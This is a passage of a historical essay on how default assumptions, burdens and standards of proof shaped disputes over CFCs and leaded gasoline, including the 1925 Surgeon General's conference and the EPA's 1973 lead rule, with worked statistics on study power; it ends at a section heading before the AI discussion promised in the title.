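# How default assumptions shaped early debates over technological hazards, from leaded gasoline to AI

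## What is a default hypothesis, and what does it settle?

A default hypothesis is the claim, either "this is safe" or "this is dangerous", that people treat as true until someone brings enough evidence against it. People need one when they disagree about whether a new technology is dangerous and the evidence is still thin. They have had such disputes over fuels, industrial chemicals, laboratory methods and physics experiments for about a century, and are now having a similar one over artificial intelligence (AI). The two sides seldom agree on which claim should be the default, and sometimes one side does not notice that it has picked one.

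A dispute in the 1970s over chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) shows the problem. These gases react with almost nothing, which made them useful in spray cans, refrigerators and foams. In June 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a prediction that the gases would drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and free chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone, the form of oxygen that screens the ground from ultraviolet radiation. The manufacturers replied that nobody had shown this happening. One of them, DuPont, wrote in a New York Times advertisement of 30 June 1975 that there was "no experimental evidence" that its gases had depleted the ozone layer (quoted in Lubkin (1975), *Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere*). Rowland answered that the manufacturers were relying on an untested hypothesis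 too, since they had no measurements to support their assumption that the gases did no harm in the stratosphere.

The companies did have test results for CFCs. Benedick (2005) recalled in testimony to the US Senate that the chemicals had passed thorough tests by the customary industrial standards and had been regarded as completely safe, but that nobody had considered what they might do thirty miles above the ground. The British scientist James Lovelock, who had measured the gases in the open air, went further and wrote in *Nature* in 1973 that their presence there "constitutes no conceivable hazard". According to Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved*, he later found this statement to be completely wrong. Lovelock had good reason to think the gases were stable, but he assumed by default that this made them harmless, and he stated the assumption as if it were a finding.

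### Four separate choices

DuPont's advertisement, short as it was, took a position on four things that people in these disputes tend to run together.

DuPont's default hypothesis was that CFCs do not damage the ozone layer. The burden of proof, the duty to provide evidence that would overturn the default hypothesis, lay first with those who disagreed, although the manufacturers were paying for some of the research. The standard of proof is how strong that evidence must be, and DuPont described it in two phrases that do not obviously mean the same thing. It said it would stop production if "reputable evidence" showed a health hazard, but it also wrote that developing "definitive information" would take three years. An interim rule sets out what people may do while the question is open. DuPont's was to keep selling CFCs, on the ground that three more years would have no significant effect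 even if Molina and Rowland were right.

The manufacturers' favourite comparison, with a criminal trial, hid the differences between these four choices. They argued that CFCs must be "presumed innocent until proven conclusively 'guilty'", in the wording of Schulz (1975), in *Synthetics, Latent Risks and Governmental Response*, a law article written during the dispute. Criminal courts keep the four choices separate. The defendant is innocent by default and the prosecutor carries the burden of proof, but the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is less than conclusive proof. The interim rule is a separate decision, since a judge can hold a defendant in custody before the trial without giving up the presumption of innocence. Science also cannot supply conclusive proof. Schulz, arguing elsewhere in the article that courts should not rely on scientific standards of proof, pointed out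 that scientists never consider a theory conclusively proved. A default of safety therefore becomes impossible to overturn if conclusive proof is required.

Each choice can change while the other three stay the same. Suppose a company sells a new floor varnish and some people suspect the fumes are harmful. At first, the varnish is assumed to be safe, a public health agency must provide the evidence against that assumption, the agency has to show that harm is more likely than not, and sales continue during a two-year inquiry.

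- Change only the default. The varnish now counts as dangerous, and the same agency must show, to the same standard, that it is safe. Sales still continue for the two years. The difference appears if the inquiry turns up nothing useful either way: under the first arrangement the varnish stays in the shops, and under the second it comes off the shelves.
- Change only the burden. The varnish still counts as safe, but the company must now pay for the studies that might show otherwise and publish them. Whoever knows the product best has to go looking for trouble.
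- Change only the standard. The agency no longer has to show that harm is more likely than not; it is enough to show that a careful toxicologist would reasonably anticipate some. Evidence that was too weak on Monday is strong enough on Tuesday, with no new experiment in between.
- Change only the interim rule. Sales stop for two years, though the varnish still counts as safe and goes back on sale unless the agency proves harm. Employers do much the same when they suspend someone on full pay.

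The first of these variations is closest to what a default settles by itself, which is what happens if the evidence never becomes good enough. If decisive evidence is likely to arrive soon, the default may matter little, and the interim rule may have more effect on how many people breathe the fumes.

In one rare case, an expert witness reached two different answers from the same evidence by applying two different standards. A mining company was dumping asbestos-bearing waste into Lake Superior, which supplied drinking water to Duluth and other communities, and the trial judge appointed Arnold Brown, a pathologist at the Mayo Clinic, as an impartial expert. According to Schulz, Brown told the court that, as a scientist, he did not think the evidence met the statistical standard of his profession. As a physician, however, he was convinced that asbestos fibres can cause cancer, and he concluded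 that they should not be in the water. Schulz doubted that Brown had the science right, since most cancer researchers then denied that anyone could demonstrate a safe level of exposure to a carcinogen.

Actual reforms rarely change only one of these choices. Under a bill put before the US Senate in 1975, a party who showed a "possibility" of harm that was more than negligible would have obtained a presumption that a threat to public health existed, which the company would then have had to rebut. The bill would have lowered the standard for the first step, switched the default once someone had met that standard, and shifted the burden to the company. Chemical Engineering and News' *The Burden of Proof* describes a similar double change in technology generally, in which innovators had begun to carry the burden and also faced "ever higher standards of proof". When several choices change together,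 it is hard to tell afterwards which one made the difference, and a historian who credits "the burden of proof" may be describing a change in the interim rule.

### A default is not a forecast

Assuming that something is safe is different from believing that it is probably safe. The belief is what statisticians call a prior probability, the degree of belief someone holds before seeing new evidence, and it can conflict with the default assumption. A juror may suspect before the first witness speaks that the defendant is probably guilty, because prosecutors seldom bring hopeless cases, but the juror must still presume innocence. An engineer may be 98% sure that a new bridge is sound and still keep it closed until it has passed a load test. The engineer is treating the bridge as dangerous by default, despite a prior probability of danger of only 2%.

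Evidence also affects defaults and degrees of belief differently. A reasonable person's degree of belief shifts a little with each new result, but people keep a default until the evidence meets the standard of proof, and then drop it altogether. So two experts can agree that a chemical is 90% likely to be harmless and still disagree about the default, because one is more worried about the remaining 10%. Showing only that a technology is probably safe does not yet give a reason to treat it as safe.

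### Why "no significant effect" can mean very little

People easily mistake a third idea, the null hypothesis of a statistical test, for a default. The null hypothesis is usually that an exposure makes no difference. The researcher assumes it is true and calculates how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the observed one. If that would happen less than 5% of the time, the researcher may by convention call the result statistically significant and reject the null hypothesis.

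Researchers usually choose "no difference" as the null hypothesis because it gives them an exact value to calculate with. Choosing it doesn't commit anyone to selling the product. Researchers can also choose a different null hypothesis. When a company wants to show that a generic drug works like the original, its statisticians commonly start from the hypothesis that the two drugs differ by more than a set margin, and the company has to gather enough data to reject it. It is a mistake to declare a product harmless because a study failed to reject the null hypothesis of no harm, since the study may have been too small to detect any harm.

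A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose a chemical doubles the rate of some illness from 1% to 2%. A study comparing 600 exposed people with 600 unexposed people should find about 12 cases in the exposed group and 6 in the other. Chance alone produces a gap that wide fairly often, so the study has only about a 30% chance of a statistically significant result. Researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group to raise that chance to 80%.

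It is possible to work out how much reassurance the smaller study ought to give. Take a toxicologist whose prior probability that the chemical has this effect is 10%. If the chemical is harmful, the study misses the effect 70% of the time. If it is harmless, the study correctly reports nothing significant 95% of the time. After a result of "no significant effect", the probability of harm is therefore

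(0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.076

The toxicologist's estimate has fallen only from 10% to 7.6%. If the study had been large enough to have 95% power, the same summary would have lowered it to about 0.6%.

Sometimes a study turns up no cases of harm at all, and this sounds much better. A simple calculation known as the rule of three gives the limit on what it can establish. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance that *n* people all escape it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The task is to find the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

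(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small values of *p*, the solution is very close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 250 people and no harm among them, the upper limit is 3/250, or 1.2%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one case in more than 95 out of 100 such studies, which is what ruling those rates out at 95% confidence means. Rates below 1.2% remain possible, and in a population of 100 million, 1.2% is 1.2 million people. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, researchers would need to examine 30,000 people and find no harm in any of them.

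Even that is generous, because the rule assumes that the 250 people resemble everyone else, that the harm would have appeared by the time the researchers looked, and that they looked for the right thing. Researchers can learn little about infants by studying healthy adult workers. A cancer typically appears some twenty years after the first exposure, as Schulz noted, so a clean result after two years is almost no evidence that the exposure doesn't cause cancer. The early tests of CFCs looked for the wrong thing.

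In the ozone dispute, too, the measurements lacked the statistical power to detect the expected effect. The Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere (1975), a group from about a dozen US agencies, estimated that ozone had fallen by roughly 0.5 to 1% by then, and possibly by 2%. Ozone levels naturally vary by more than this from day to day and year to year. The group judged that the average would have to fall by 5 to 10%, and stay down for several years, before anyone could attribute the change to human activity with reasonable statistical reliability. DuPont could therefore truthfully report that no measurement had shown depletion, but it could have reported this whether Molina and Rowland were right or wrong, so the report was almost no evidence of safety.

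### Two ways to be wrong

Anyone who sets an interim rule or acts on a default can make two kinds of mistake: restricting something that turns out to be safe (a false alarm) or allowing something that turns out to be harmful (a missed hazard). When the default is to assume safety, requiring stronger proof of harm makes false alarms rarer and missed hazards more common, and requiring weaker proof does the reverse. Reducing both kinds of mistake requires better evidence.

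The customary statistical test limits only one of the two mistakes. With a 5% threshold, only about one harmless chemical in twenty will look harmful by chance. There is no such limit on the share of harmful chemicals missed, and in the example with 600 people in each group, the study would miss seven out of ten. A regulator who waits for statistical significance before acting has in effect given priority to avoiding false alarms. That may be sensible where a restriction would be costly and the possible harm is mild, but it requires a judgment about the consequences of each mistake, which can't be derived from the statistics. Brown considered those consequences when he went from speaking as a scientist to speaking as a physician. He told the court that if he had to err, he would err on the side of what was best for the greatest number.

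None of this shows that a default decides how a dispute ends. People who already want a product on the market have good reason to favour the default assumption that it is safe, so the default may reflect their influence more than it causes the outcome. Four historical disputes allow a comparison.

In the first, American companies began selling gasoline in 1923 that contained tetraethyl lead, a compound that stops engine knock, and health officials had to judge whether the lead would poison workers and the public. In the second, governments had to decide what to do about CFCs while the predicted loss of ozone was still too small to measure. In the third, biologists in the early 1970s learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. They usually copied it inside bacteria, and some worried that these bacteria might spread disease. In the fourth, physicists building more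 powerful particle colliders had to answer the suggestion that a collision might create something that could destroy the Earth.

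## Why was leaded gasoline allowed back on sale in 1926?

Leaded gasoline went off sale across most of the United States in May 1925 and returned about a year later, after a committee of seven medical scientists found "no good grounds" for a ban. The committee's members found no lead poisoning they could recognise among men who used the fuel, but they did not call it safe, and they warned that longer experience might change their conclusion. Whether these findings justified resuming sales depended on what people assumed about the fuel's safety until more evidence was available.

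Doctors had known for centuries that lead poisoned miners and printers. Alice Hamilton, a physician who became the leading American authority on lead poisoning, had found more than 500 cases in Illinois, as Kovarik recounts in *Ethyl* (2005). In October 1922, before leaded gasoline went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead oxide dust would probably linger near the ground on busy streets. Surgeon General Hugh Cumming, who headed the service, asked the makers whether they had considered the danger. According to Rosner and Markowitz in *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985), the reply came from Thomas Midgley, whose team at General Motors had discovered tetraethyl lead's effect on engines. He wrote that the company had given the question very serious thought and that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead, although it had no experimental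 data.

Workers then began to die from exposure to concentrated tetraethyl lead, which enters the body through the skin and lungs and, in heavy doses, causes hallucinations and violent mania. Men died at DuPont's Deepwater plant in New Jersey, and General Motors had two deaths at Dayton, Ohio, without much public notice. In late October 1924, at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey, 5 of 49 workers died within days and 35 others developed tremors, palsies or hallucinations. Counts of the dead at all three sites range from 11, the number Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau used in 1925, to at least 19 in Kovarik's history. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded gasoline.

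On 5 May 1925 the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which General Motors and its partners had set up to market tetraethyl lead, stopped distributing it. That date, given in the US Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926), is two weeks before the federal conference at which Rosner and Markowitz say critics won the halt. The company had therefore chosen to stop distribution itself and, outside the places with bans, could resume it when it liked. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, calls the halt a "masterful public relations exercise".

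Surgeon General Hugh Cumming had no legal power to restrict sales of leaded gasoline. No federal law gave the US Public Health Service authority over shipments of such a substance, even if it turned out to injure the public. According to the service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), Cumming opened the conference in Washington on 20 May by telling delegates that it was "in no sense a legal hearing". He also said that restrictions were a matter for states and cities, and that assurances he had received made him certain none would be needed. His service could investigate and publish, but it relied on the companies' goodwill for anything more.

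### One day of argument

Charles Kettering, the president of Ethyl, began by explaining the purpose of the fuel. A car engine of the time turned about 5% of the energy in gasoline into useful work. Compressing the fuel and air more before the spark would raise that figure, but ordinary gasoline then burned too violently and the engine knocked. Tetraethyl lead stopped the knock at a dose of about one-thirteenth of 1%. Kettering said that engines designed for it could be at least 50% more efficient. The country was about to burn 12 billion gallons of gasoline in a year, and people were worried about running out of oil.

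General Motors had hired Robert Kehoe, a physiologist at the University of Cincinnati, to deal with the poisonings at Dayton. Speaking for the companies, he offered to stop distribution immediately if anyone showed that "an actual hazard" existed in handling the fuel or breathing its exhaust. But he said the companies would act only on facts and would not discard such a useful material because of an opinion. Nriagu calls this the "show me the data" paradigm, and the historian Alan Loeb has called it the Kehoe rule.

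Kehoe assumed by default that the fuel was safe and put the burden of proof on anyone who disagreed. The promise committed the companies to little, because nobody could enforce it and Kehoe did not say how much evidence would make a hazard "actual". His division between fact and opinion also left no room for forecasts, so in 1925 a warning about poisoning that would take fifteen years to appear could only count as opinion.

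Frank Howard, who spoke for Ethyl and Standard Oil, said more bluntly that only "proofs of the fact", not fears, could justify stopping the development of leaded gasoline. He called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments. He also observed, correctly, that most of the facts presented that day favoured the fuel, but the companies had produced or paid for most of those facts.

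Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had already made the kind of forecast that Kehoe's rule excluded. In a speech on 21 April, which Mielke quotes in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (2018), he predicted that the poisoning would come on "so insidiously" that leaded gasoline would be in nearly universal use before the public or the government noticed. At the conference, he said that an ordinary physician could recognise lead poisoning from a stomach ache and the other textbook signs, but that inhaled lead produced different symptoms. He thought 999 physicians in 1,000 would miss a mild case.

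This answered the other side's best argument. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio Department of Health said that 27 months of public use should have brought some poisonings to light. Henry Vaughan, the president of the American Public Health Association, said that nothing in large cities' statistics would justify a health commissioner in stopping sales. If Henderson was right about the doctors, the statistics would have looked the same whether or not the fuel was making people mildly ill. Few people knew at the time that Hayhurst was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, which Rosner and Markowitz later found in government archives.

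A hospital doctor named Touart, who had treated 39 of the Bayway men, proposed the opposite. Some of the men had lead in their stools but no symptoms he could find, so he suspected that other people were carrying lead without knowing it. He argued that because the fuel was under suspicion, it should stay off the market until somebody had "conclusively shown that it is not poisonous". This reversed both the default and the burden of proof. Touart took the word "conclusively" from what he understood to be the industry's own offer. But conclusive proof of safety is no easier to get than conclusive proof of harm, so his rule, taken literally, would have kept the fuel off sale permanently.

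The conference sided with neither man and asked the Surgeon General to appoint seven experts, who were to report by 1 January if possible. It also endorsed the halt in sales and insisted that only public money pay for the investigation.

### The factory and the street

The resolution limited the experts to reporting on the hazard from "retail distribution and general use", which left out the factories, where all the known deaths had happened.

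The companies had presented the factory deaths as a problem they could fix. DuPont's representative described better ventilation at Deepwater. Midgley said "careful discipline of our men" was essential, implying that the workers had been at fault. Kehoe reported 18 cases of poisoning among about 100 workers at Dayton since August 1924, and expected closer supervision to eliminate the hazard. Everybody agreed that the factory deaths had to stop. Once the companies had promised to stop them, the deaths no longer counted as a reason to keep the fuel from motorists, and the committee later wrote that the accidents "threw no direct light" on its question.

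There was a respectable scientific reason to separate the danger to factory workers from the danger to the public. The workers had handled the concentrated liquid, while the fuel in a motorist's tank contained about one part in 1,300, and most of that burned into other lead compounds before anyone breathed it. The illness at Bayway also did not look like ordinary lead poisoning. But the critics' only strong evidence concerned the workers, and hardly anyone had evidence about the public. Because the fuel was presumed safe until shown to be harmful, this lack of evidence favoured it. Hamilton thought the difference between factory and public exposure counted against the fuel. She told the conference that a company could control conditions inside a factory, "but how are you going to control the whole country?"

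### What the committee measured

James Leake, a Public Health Service surgeon, ran the investigation for the committee. To meet the deadline, he needed people who had already used the fuel for a long time, and he found them in Dayton and Cincinnati, where some consumers still had supplies. His team examined 252 men in October and early November 1925.

| Men examined | Number | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
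| Drivers for the city of Dayton | 36 | Ordinary gasoline |
| Drivers for a Dayton utility company | 77 | Leaded gasoline |
| Garage and filling-station workers | 21 | Ordinary gasoline |
| Garage and filling-station workers | 57 | Leaded gasoline |
| Workers in two plants with heavy lead dust | 61 | Known lead hazard |

The last group was included to test the methods, since an examination that missed lead poisoning in those plants would miss it anywhere. The study was also blind. One physician took each man's work history and gave him a random number, and the other three physicians and the laboratory staff were not told which group he belonged to. They took a medical history and tested the strength of his wrist and finger muscles, which lead weakens. They also measured the lead in his faeces and counted stippled red blood cells, whose dark specks can be a sign that the body has absorbed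 lead.

The two groups of drivers had practically identical results, with definite stippling in 12% of the men in each. But the garage workers who handled leaded fuel excreted more lead than those who did not, and had more stippled cells. The committee thought that these results suggested "a beginning storage of lead" and that the leaded fuel had probably caused the difference. The effect was small compared with that in the two dusty plants, where more than 90% of the men had stippling and some had clear symptoms of poisoning.

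One man's case shows how hard it would have been to identify slight lead poisoning. He had driven on leaded gasoline for 22 months, then spent four and a half months filling 50 to 70 tanks a night in a garage with almost no ventilation. He reported drowsiness, twitching arms, dizziness, and pins and needles, and his field of vision had narrowed. But two quarts of the fuel had also splashed in his face twelve days earlier, and the garage air contained enough carbon monoxide to make an observer ill. The committee counted him as a case of eye irritation. It may have been right, since he was back at work about four weeks after the accident and later said he felt well, apart from some blurring when he read.

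On 17 January 1926 the committee reported that there were "at present" no good grounds for prohibiting the fuel, provided that the states regulated it properly. Its members acknowledged that they had studied few people for a short time, and that conditions might become very different if leaded gasoline became widespread. They warned that even the slight storage of lead they had seen might eventually produce poisoning in susceptible people, or "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". They asked Congress to pay for further study.

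Under Kehoe's rule, sales could resume after this report because nobody had shown an actual hazard, but under Touart's the halt should continue because nobody had shown that the fuel was harmless. The committee followed Kehoe's rule without discussing the choice, since it asked whether there were grounds for prohibiting the fuel but never whether there were grounds for selling it. Even if it had sided with Touart, the committee could only have given advice, which Ethyl was free to ignore wherever a state or city had not acted.

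### Why two years was too short

The men exposed to leaded gasoline had used it for a median of about two years, and the committee stated that its negative result held only for that long. A larger study over the same period would still have missed harm that takes longer to appear. Suppose a driver's body stores the same small amount of lead every week, and symptoms begin after ten years. After two years, each driver would have a fifth of the lead needed to cause symptoms, and a study would find no poisoning whether it examined 77 drivers or 77,000. For the 134 exposed men, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 2.2% on the rate of poisoning, but only for harm that had already had time to appear.

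The extra lead in the garage workers was consistent both with the early years of such a build-up and with what became Kehoe's theory, that the body soon reaches a balance and gets rid of lead as fast as it comes in. Nobody could tell which explanation was right without following the same men for much longer.

Comparing the two groups of drivers could not show the effect of lead in the street air, because both groups worked out of Dayton and breathed the same air. That air also contained little lead from gasoline yet, since leaded fuel had never made up more than 5% of gasoline sales in either city. If its share rose to 90%, as it later did nationally, the same traffic would give off eighteen times as much lead. In July 1925, Burnham had calculated in a letter to the *New York Times* that 15 billion gallons of leaded gasoline, the sales that Standard Oil officials expected, would spread 50,000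 tons of lead over the country's streets in a year.

Reid Hunt of Harvard, a member of the committee, tried to estimate the public's future exposure. Kovarik reports that Hunt relied on an Ethyl laboratory test in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine and half of the rest went into the oil, leaving only 15% for the exhaust. His estimate was very low. Kovarik calls it a miscalculation, and a rough check supports him. At the strength the Public Health Service later recommended, a gallon contained about 3 grams of lead. If 70% of that stayed in the engine, a car that burned 500 gallons a year would have accumulated about a kilogram of lead in its engine every year.

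The committee also examined only adult men, even though American doctors had reported in 1914 that a child had died after chewing lead paint off a crib, according to Needleman and Gee in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. Its evidence therefore left out children, who were the most likely to be among the "susceptible individuals" in its warning.

### The case for letting it back

The decision looked more reasonable in January 1926 than it does now. The committee's study was much better than the one Kehoe had brought to the conference, which covered 30 exposed men and also found lead in unexposed men. Drivers had burned about 300 million gallons of leaded fuel. Leake's team followed up rumours of injury with local doctors, health officers and labour leaders, but could not confirm a single case of lead poisoning from the fuel's use on the road. The early alarm had also been partly mistaken.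 *The Ethyl conflict & the media* explains that when Henderson first warned that one faulty car could spread mania along Fifth Avenue, he believed the public would be exposed to undiluted tetraethyl lead. Leaded gasoline also offered a large saving of fuel to weigh against a danger that nobody had been able to find.

The committee also had reason to regard its answer as temporary. It expected the government to keep monitoring the fuel and the states to adopt rules on how much lead the fuel could contain and how workers should be protected. The Public Health Service drafted these rules. On 19 January a second conference adopted the report unanimously. The official attendance list includes both Hamilton and Burnham.

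The report described the evidence fairly, but it was a weaker basis for resuming sales, because sales would be hard to reverse. The saving that Kettering promised would come only when manufacturers had built engines that needed the better fuel, and each of those engines would be a reason to keep selling it. Henderson had predicted that large numbers of such cars would be on the road by the time anyone noticed the harm. Revising the committee's opinion in five years would be much easier than changing the country's fuel, which the United States did not begin to do for half a century.

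### Was there anything else to use?

If leaded gasoline was in fact safe, the harm from keeping it off sale depended on what motorists would have burned instead. In April 1925 Midgley told the American Chemical Society that tetraethyl lead was the only available material that would prevent knock. Kovarik calls this deceit, and he has good evidence that Midgley knew better. In October 1921 Midgley had driven from Dayton to Indianapolis on gasoline containing 30% alcohol and praised the fuel to his fellow engineers. A few months after the conference, Howard wrote privately that blends with benzol, a liquid made from coal, prevented knock as well as Ethyl's product or better. About two dozen other countries already used alcohol blends.

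Kettering was more careful than Midgley. He told the conference that benzol and alcohols prevented knock, but said they could not do so for the great volume of ordinary fuel. Iodine and aniline also worked, he said, but nobody could get enough of either. Quantity was a real difficulty, since a blend needed 10 to 20% alcohol to match leaded gasoline, or between 1.2 and 2.4 billion gallons for the whole country in 1925. Midgley had estimated in 1921 that benzol could supply only about a fifth of the fuel the country needed. Benzol was also unsafe, since its main ingredient, benzene, later proved to cause cancer.

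The two sides disagreed most about price. In 1921 Midgley put the cost of alcohol made from farm waste at two dollars a gallon, Needleman and Gee report. Ford, a competitor of General Motors, wrote to the committee member C.-E. A. Winslow that producers were making alcohol for 10 to 20 cents a gallon. The alcohol in a gallon of 10% blend would cost 20 cents at Midgley's price but only one or two cents at Ford's, close to the one cent it cost to treat a gallon with tetraethyl lead. The alcohol would also replace some of the gasoline.

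The conference could have asked both companies to explain their figures. According to a newspaper account that Kovarik quotes, the organisers had planned to hear from people with rival additives but decided at the last minute that the subject was outside the conference's scope. Hamilton told Kettering in a hallway that there were thousands of better things than lead to put in gasoline, and he offered her twice her salary to name one. Winslow later urged a continued search for additives that contained less poisonous metals or no metal, but the final report left out his recommendation.

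### Who would look for the harm

Sales resumed in June 1926. *Ethyl Gas* (Sparks, 1926), a critical article in the communist *Daily Worker*, described big signs at Standard Oil stations announcing Ethyl's return. New York City kept its ban for about two more years. According to Needleman and Gee, the Public Health Service recommended a limit of 3 cubic centimetres of tetraethyl lead per gallon, and Ethyl's quick agreement removed the pressure for binding rules.

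The industry took over the further research that the committee had asked for. Kehoe argued that, since the committee had found no immediate danger to the public, the studies should go on "at the expense of the industry most concerned", under the supervision of the Public Health Service. The service, which had told the 1925 conference that it had no funds for an earlier investigation, paid for no follow-up. Kehoe published his own study in 1928 and found no evidence of a hazard. Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors gave $130,000 to start the Kettering Laboratory in Cincinnati. Kehoe directed it while also serving as Ethyl's medical director.

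Before the conference, General Motors had funded the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. Rosner and Markowitz compared successive drafts of the contract and found that the bureau was fairly free to report its conclusions in September 1923, but that by the following August Ethyl had won the right to comment on, criticise and approve any paper before publication. Henderson turned down General Motors' offer to study tetraethyl lead because he wanted more freedom than it allowed.

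Kehoe's rule gave the critics the burden of proof but left them without the means to meet it. They needed to follow large numbers of people for many years, and the only organisations paying for such work would lose their market if it showed that the fuel was harmful. Mielke points out that before the 1940s nobody could measure lead in small enough quantities to understand what the fuel was doing, so even a well-funded public programme might have found little at first. But it would have kept records and had no reason to stop looking. For roughly the next forty years, almost all the research on the question came from the industry or from scientists it paid, and Kehoe told the president of his university that the Kettering Laboratory was the only source of new information on it.

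## What did it take to reverse the presumption that leaded gasoline was safe?

The US government first ordered refiners to cut the lead in gasoline on health grounds in 1973, and a federal appeals court upheld the order by five votes to four in 1976. *Precautionary Controls* (1976), a commentary on the case in Environmental Law Reporter, notes that judges on both sides acknowledged in their opinions that the studies of airborne lead were inconclusive. New proof of harm therefore cannot explain the reversal. But since 1926, scientists had lost their best reason for thinking that everyday lead levels were natural, and Congress had given a federal agency the power to restrict a fuel because it was dangerous.

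### Was lead a normal part of the body?

Kehoe argued that lead had always been present in the human body and did no harm below a threshold. He had found lead in men at Dayton who were classed as unexposed, but critics objected that they worked in a contaminated plant. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, describes how Kehoe then tested the soil, food, water, dishes and people in a farming village outside Mexico City. The villagers had lead in their bodies too, and Kehoe concluded that it was a normal constituent. In his lecture *The Metabolism of Lead in Man in Health and Disease*, Kehoe (1960) called lead's presence in human tissue inevitable.

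But the villagers cooked in and ate from pottery that contained lead, which Kehoe had measured and dismissed. His data from the village therefore could not show how much lead a body contains without man-made sources. Even data from a village without those sources would have shown only that some lead in the body is natural, not that it is harmless, since arsenic also occurs naturally in some well water and poisons the people who drink it.

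Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), came across lead contamination while measuring isotopes to date the Earth. His chemicals contained far more lead than theory predicted, so he built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water. Other laboratories, including Kehoe's, had lead in their reagents and air, which raised every reading and made exposed and unexposed people harder to tell apart.

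In 1965 Patterson argued that calling lead levels "normal" confused typical levels, which people had at the time, with natural levels, which they would have had if nobody had mined or burned lead. Caltech's *Lead*, an October 1965 summary of his work, put the average American's blood at 0.25 parts per million of lead (about 25 micrograms per decilitre in the units doctors now use). Doctors recognised lead poisoning at 0.5 to 0.8 parts per million, so the average person already had a third to a half of the level considered poisoning.

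Patterson also estimated how much lead a person absorbed each day, in micrograms:

| Source | Natural level (inferred) | American city dweller, 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 20 |
| Water | 0.05 | 1 |
| Air | 0.004 | 10 |
| Total | about 1 | 31 |

Smoking a pack and a half of cigarettes a day added another 10. Americans were absorbing about 30 times the natural amount of lead, and Patterson estimated that their bodies stored about 100 times the natural amount.

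He had inferred the natural levels, since nobody had yet measured an uncontaminated person. He compared the amounts of several other metals, such as calcium and barium, in the environment and in people, and used their chemical similarities to lead to estimate how much lead a body would hold in a clean world. His later measurements of mummies from before the Iron Age supported the ratio, Needleman reports. The evidence about where the lead came from was more direct. Lead in Los Angeles air, San Diego gasoline and snow on a remote slope of Mount Lassen had the same mix of isotopes, which differed from that of lead deposited on the nearby sea floor in prehistoric times.

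None of this showed that anyone was ill, since a body might tolerate 100 times the natural amount of lead. When a journal asked Kehoe to review Patterson's article, he recommended publishing it so that Patterson would display his faults, and wrote that human physiology appeared flexible enough to cope with the extra lead. Patterson thought a few thousand years was much too short for people to have adapted. Neither man had good evidence about the effects of low doses, but Kehoe could no longer presume that this much lead was harmless on the ground that people had always lived with it.

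Kehoe and Patterson testified a week apart at Senate hearings in June 1966. Senator Edmund Muskie asked Kehoe whether doctors agreed that lead was harmless below the level of recognised poisoning. Kehoe replied that not many people would be as certain of it as he was. Patterson told Muskie that the body responds to a poison by degrees, rather than going suddenly from no response to illness. Surgeon General William Stewart had already testified that lower exposures to lead might have subtle but serious effects, especially on children and pregnant women.

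### A case built without conclusive proof

The Clean Air Act of 1970 gave the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a power that the Surgeon General had lacked in 1925, to control or prohibit any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The default had not changed, since an additive stayed on sale until EPA made a case against it, but the burden of proof now fell on a public agency with a staff and legal powers. Congress had not specified how strong the agency's evidence must be.

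EPA proposed a limit in February 1972. Bridbord and Hanson, who worked on the rule in their first full-time jobs, got the task mainly because nobody else was available. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009), they recall that the agency did not think the act required irrefutable evidence of harm. EPA reasoned that city air often contained more than 2 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, which helped push some people's blood lead above 40 micrograms per decilitre. At that level lead interferes with how the body makes haem, the part of haemoglobin that carries oxygen, and EPA regarded this as an early step towards damage to the nervous system.

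Both independent scientists and the industry criticised the equation that EPA had used to link lead in air to lead in blood. The studies behind it had not separated airborne lead from lead in food, paint and dust. The agency dropped the equation and proposed the rule again in January 1973, arguing instead that lead from exhaust settles in roadside dirt, which small children swallow. This dirt contained thousands of parts per million of lead. A study around a smelter in El Paso had also found that lead in soil and house dust was related to lead in children's blood.

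The EPA left Patterson's findings out of its main case, although its officials thought he might well be right. They could not turn his ratio into a limit on lead per gallon, and they feared that a court might strike down the whole rule if the industry discredited him.

Other departments opposed the rule. Elliot Richardson, the secretary of health, education and welfare, wrote that there was "no firm evidence at this time" that lead from gasoline harmed the general public. Many health officials also worried that a campaign about gasoline would draw money and attention away from lead paint, which caused the worst poisonings in children. EPA issued the final rule late in 1973, after the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, won a court order giving the agency 30 days to decide. The rule required refiners to cut the average lead in their gasoline to 0.5 grams per gallon over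 five years.

### Two readings of "endanger"

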